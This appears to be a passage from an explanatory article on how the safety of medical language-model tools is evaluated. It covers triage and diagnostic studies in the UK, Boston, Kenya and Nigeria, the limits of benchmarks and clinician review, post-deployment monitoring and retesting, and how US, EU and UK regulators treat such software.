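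Participants who used a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. The models alone were right about the level of care in 56% of cases, and participants using them in less than 44%. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model's advice to one was to seek emergency care, and to the other to lie down in a dark room.

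Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the scenario. Language models simulating users did better than the real participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. This is a reason for caution about Doctorina MedBench and other tests that rely on simulated patients.

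Nobody in the study was ill, and someone with real chest pain might type a more careful message. The three models are also old, and newer ones probably ask better questions. That could reduce the first drop, but users would still have to recognise and follow the right advice.

### Emergency patients and clinic patients in Boston

Two studies from 2026 led by the Boston physician Peter Brodeur involved real patients. The first, published in *Science*, is the comparison mentioned earlier in which a model matched or exceeded physicians on text-based triage. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, in one part of the study a language model and attending physicians gave second opinions on randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They gave these for three points in each patient's stay: arrival, first contact with a physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care.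 Two doctors rated the opinions on 76 cases without knowing which came from the model. Jiang and colleagues point out that the model worked only from text, so it couldn't see or examine the patients.

The press release said the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro calls this too optimistic, because the task was to suggest diagnoses, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. The comparison therefore doesn't measure harm to patients. It is also too small to detect rare dangers. Even if none of the 76 cases had produced a dangerous opinion, the true rate could be as high as 4%.

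In the second study, patients talked to the AI themselves. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. A hundred patients used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinic sent their clinicians the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became distressed or asked to stop.

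The supervisors didn't stop any of the conversations but spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date that AMIE had wrong. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list had included it in 90% of 98 cases and put it first in 56%.

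With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The patients were at lower risk than people who might use such a system at home, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, and the supervisor corrected errors before the patient left the call. The study is therefore good evidence that a closely supervised system can work in a clinic, but it can't show what would happen without the supervisor. The 90% figure may also be somewhat too high, because the clinicians received AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients.

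### Fewer errors on paper in Kenya

The largest studies come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model, checks the record as the clinical officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

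*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians. 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing who had used AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 55% to 48%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and the calls reached less than 40% of patients.

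The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the documentation and not in the care. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. GPT-4.1 also rated the notes, and its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors and 19% fewer diagnostic errors, a larger improvement than the physicians found. Relying on GPT-4.1 alone would therefore have overstated the benefit by the physicians' standard.

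Having a second clinician see the same patient is one way to avoid the problem with notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients, then assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions, so the comparison didn't rest only on the physicians' judgment.

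In a separate Kenyan trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

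The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and only 24 saw one without it, while at another, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without it. If treatment failed more often at clinics where many patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was, so adjusting is reasonable. The adjusted result suggests between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which makes a large benefit unlikely and a small one possible.

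Experts again rated the AI group's notes as better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but there was no detectable improvement in patients' health. Most of the patients may have had illnesses that clear up even without the best treatment, and Penda's care was already relatively good. Two weeks may also be too short for some benefits to appear.

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the assistance "was safe", which is a stronger claim than the data support. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, warning that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. With no serious adverse events attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,600, even if the reviewers recognised every injury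 it caused.

### Do benchmark scores predict harm to patients?

The table lists the studies in the order above, leaving out the Nigerian one.

| Study | Comparator | Safety outcome | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health test | Urgency set by physicians | Under-triage | Inferred from written cases |
| NOHARM physician study | The same physicians without AI | Severity-weighted score | Inferred from expert ratings |
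| UK public study | Participants using their usual sources | Choice of care | Inferred from written scenarios |
| Boston emergency study | Physicians' second opinions | Quality of diagnosis | Not measured |
| AMIE clinic study | None for safety | Conversations stopped by a supervisor | Supervisors watched for it, without a control group |
| First Kenyan study | Clinicians without the tool | Errors in notes | Partly measured, by phone calls and incident reports |
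| Kenyan trial | Clinicians without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | Measured |

None of these studies shows that a system with a better benchmark score injures fewer patients. The Kenyan trial measured harm, but it tested only one tool, and researchers would need to test several to see whether benchmark scores correlate with harm. The closest evidence is from Bean and colleagues, who compared exam scores with users' choices and found almost no relationship.

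Such a study would be expensive because serious failures are uncommon. If two systems had treatment failure rates of 2.0% and 1.6%, the study would need about 17,000 patients per system to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each clinician treated many of them. Hospitals could get an earlier indication by comparing benchmark scores with how often clinicians catch a dangerous suggestion before it causes harm. These near misses are more common than injuries, but a hospital whose clinicians read carelessly would record fewer of them.

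### Does clinician review make model errors tolerable?

Developers often argue that a model's errors are acceptable because a clinician checks every answer. This holds only if clinicians read each answer, recognise the errors and still use the good advice.

Clinicians don't always read the transcript or summary before an appointment. In the AMIE study, they reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to review either. Research staff sent the transcripts by email, so clinicians would probably read them more often if the system were built into the patient record, but on some days in a busy clinic nobody would read them.

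The best evidence on how clinicians use the advice comes from the Kenyan trial, where experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. They rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Only 42 alerts were rated unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 674 of those decisions came after advice that was neutral or better, and most of them must have been failures to act on acceptable advice.

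That is the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. The physicians in the NOHARM study also ignored good suggestions. But 42 unsafe alerts are too few to show how often clinicians follow bad advice, so we can't conclude that automation bias is rare. A better test would plant errors, as in the tests of LLM judges. Researchers could show some clinicians a sound answer and others a copy with one dangerous change, then count how many final plans contain the error. At least half of the changes should be deletions.

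Suppose a system makes 100 severe errors, of which 80 are omissions and 20 are harmful recommendations, such as wrong doses. A reviewer who catches 15 of the harmful recommendations but only 20 of the omissions would miss 65 errors. A hospital that tested this reviewer only on wrong doses would believe that review catches three-quarters of severe errors, when it catches about a third.

Reviewers can easily miss problems in well-written text. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three senior physicians grade ward-round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning, without knowing who had written them. DeepSeek's records scored slightly higher on average for quality than those of the hospital's physicians (24.1 against 23.9 out of 25), but had more than twice as many omissions (1.6 per record against 0.7).

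Zhu and colleagues recommend mandatory physician review, mainly because eight of DeepSeek's records and five of ChatGPT's could have caused serious harm, compared with two of the physicians'. They report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the counts give a p-value of about 0.16, so it could be due to chance. The difference in omissions is much too large to be due to chance, but they did not test whether review would catch the omissions.

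Review probably prevents some injuries, and the NOHARM study shows that physicians add useful actions of their own. But review sometimes fails, so a hospital that relies on it as a safeguard should measure how often this happens under normal time pressure.

### Sampling answers once the system is in use

Patients, users and models keep changing after a trial ends, so monitoring needs to continue. Penda's monitoring is an unusually well-documented example. Before the 2025 studies, its quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and rated none of the outputs harmful. That was reasonable evidence for a larger test, but the audit could easily have missed a rare problem. In the later trial, experts rated 1.1% of the red alerts as clearly unsafe. If the earlier version's outputs were unsafe at the same rate, an audit of 100 would have found no unsafe outputs about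 a third of the time.

In the first study, Penda also ran AI Consult in silent mode for the control group, which showed what alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda therefore began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell substantially.

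That share is a useful measure of whether people act on the tool, but it is calculated as if the tool's ratings were always correct. It therefore misses cases where AI Consult showed green but should have shown red. Clinicians have to read a random sample of visits without alerts to find those cases.

A hospital can save reviewers' time by sampling suspicious answers more heavily, as long as it weights the results. Suppose an LLM judge flags 10% of a system's answers. Physicians read 200 of the flagged answers and find 60 unsafe (30%), then read 300 of the others and find three unsafe (1%). The overall rate is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 1% = 3.9%. Nearly a quarter of the unsafe answers are among those the judge did not flag, and the physicians would have missed them by reading only flagged answers.

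Incident reports cover injuries and near misses that somebody noticed and linked to the system. They can reveal a new kind of failure quickly, but the system's omissions are easy to miss because a patient whose cancer went undiagnosed may not return for months. An empty incident log is therefore weak evidence of safety. The hospital can also look for patients who came back, were admitted or died soon after the system advised on their care, and check whether the advice left something out.

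The number of reports should be divided by the number of times the system was used. Ten reports in 100,000 consultations is a rate of one per 10,000, while four reports in 5,000 consultations is a rate of eight per 10,000. As in a benchmark, only cases where the danger was possible should count, so consultations about acne should be left out when calculating the rate of missed heart attacks. The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is, so a rise after the hospital adds a "report this answer" button may mean that people are reporting a larger share of the problems.

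### Testing again after an update

The system being tested may change during a study. After 50 conversations, the AMIE researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, and no conversation with either model needed to be stopped. But with only about 50 conversations per model, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as 6% for each. While Wu and colleagues were testing clinical products by hand, one company said it was updating its product and asked them to repeat the test. They published both results.

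A change to the model, the prompt, the search sources or the alert threshold can alter the advice. Before accepting a change, a hospital can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of private cases and have physicians read the answers that differ. It can then run the new version in silent mode on live patients, because some faults appear only under real conditions. When Penda staff watched clinicians at work, they found that AI Consult had become so slow under heavy use that its warnings arrived too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

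Hospitals should also ask suppliers to announce updates and keep the previous version available. Otherwise, they may not discover that an update has made the model worse until a patient is injured.

### What regulators require

In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software for health professionals, but not software that advises patients. Among other conditions, exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of relying mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation in the January 2026 revision of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The agency said it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software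 that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

The American exemption therefore relies on clinician review, which the studies above show has limits. A physician can check an answer's recommendations by following its citations, but the citations won't show what the answer left out.

Manufacturers of software that counts as a device must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. They can also agree certain updates with the agency in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what may change and how the manufacturer will test it.

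The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for software that professionals can check. If the manufacturer intends the software to inform the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients, it is generally a device and usually needs assessment by an outside body. The manufacturer must then monitor it in use and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act classes such devices as high-risk and adds requirements for logging and human oversight, including measures to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. June 2025 guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group explains how the two laws apply together. The high-risk rules for devices were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year.

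In the United Kingdom, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance, AI scribes, which write notes from a recorded consultation, are likely to count as devices if they go beyond transcription to produce summaries. Since June 2025, stricter regulations in Great Britain have required device manufacturers to run a monitoring system and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

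General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside device rules in all three places if their makers don't present them as medical products, but the boundary is hard to draw. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that consumer tools function as triage tools despite disclaimers that they are not for diagnosis or treatment, and they quote OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Health as able to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". They suggest that such products may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. Without it, a chatbot that advises millions of people directly could be subject to less mandatory testing and incident reporting than a hospital tool whose output a physician checks.
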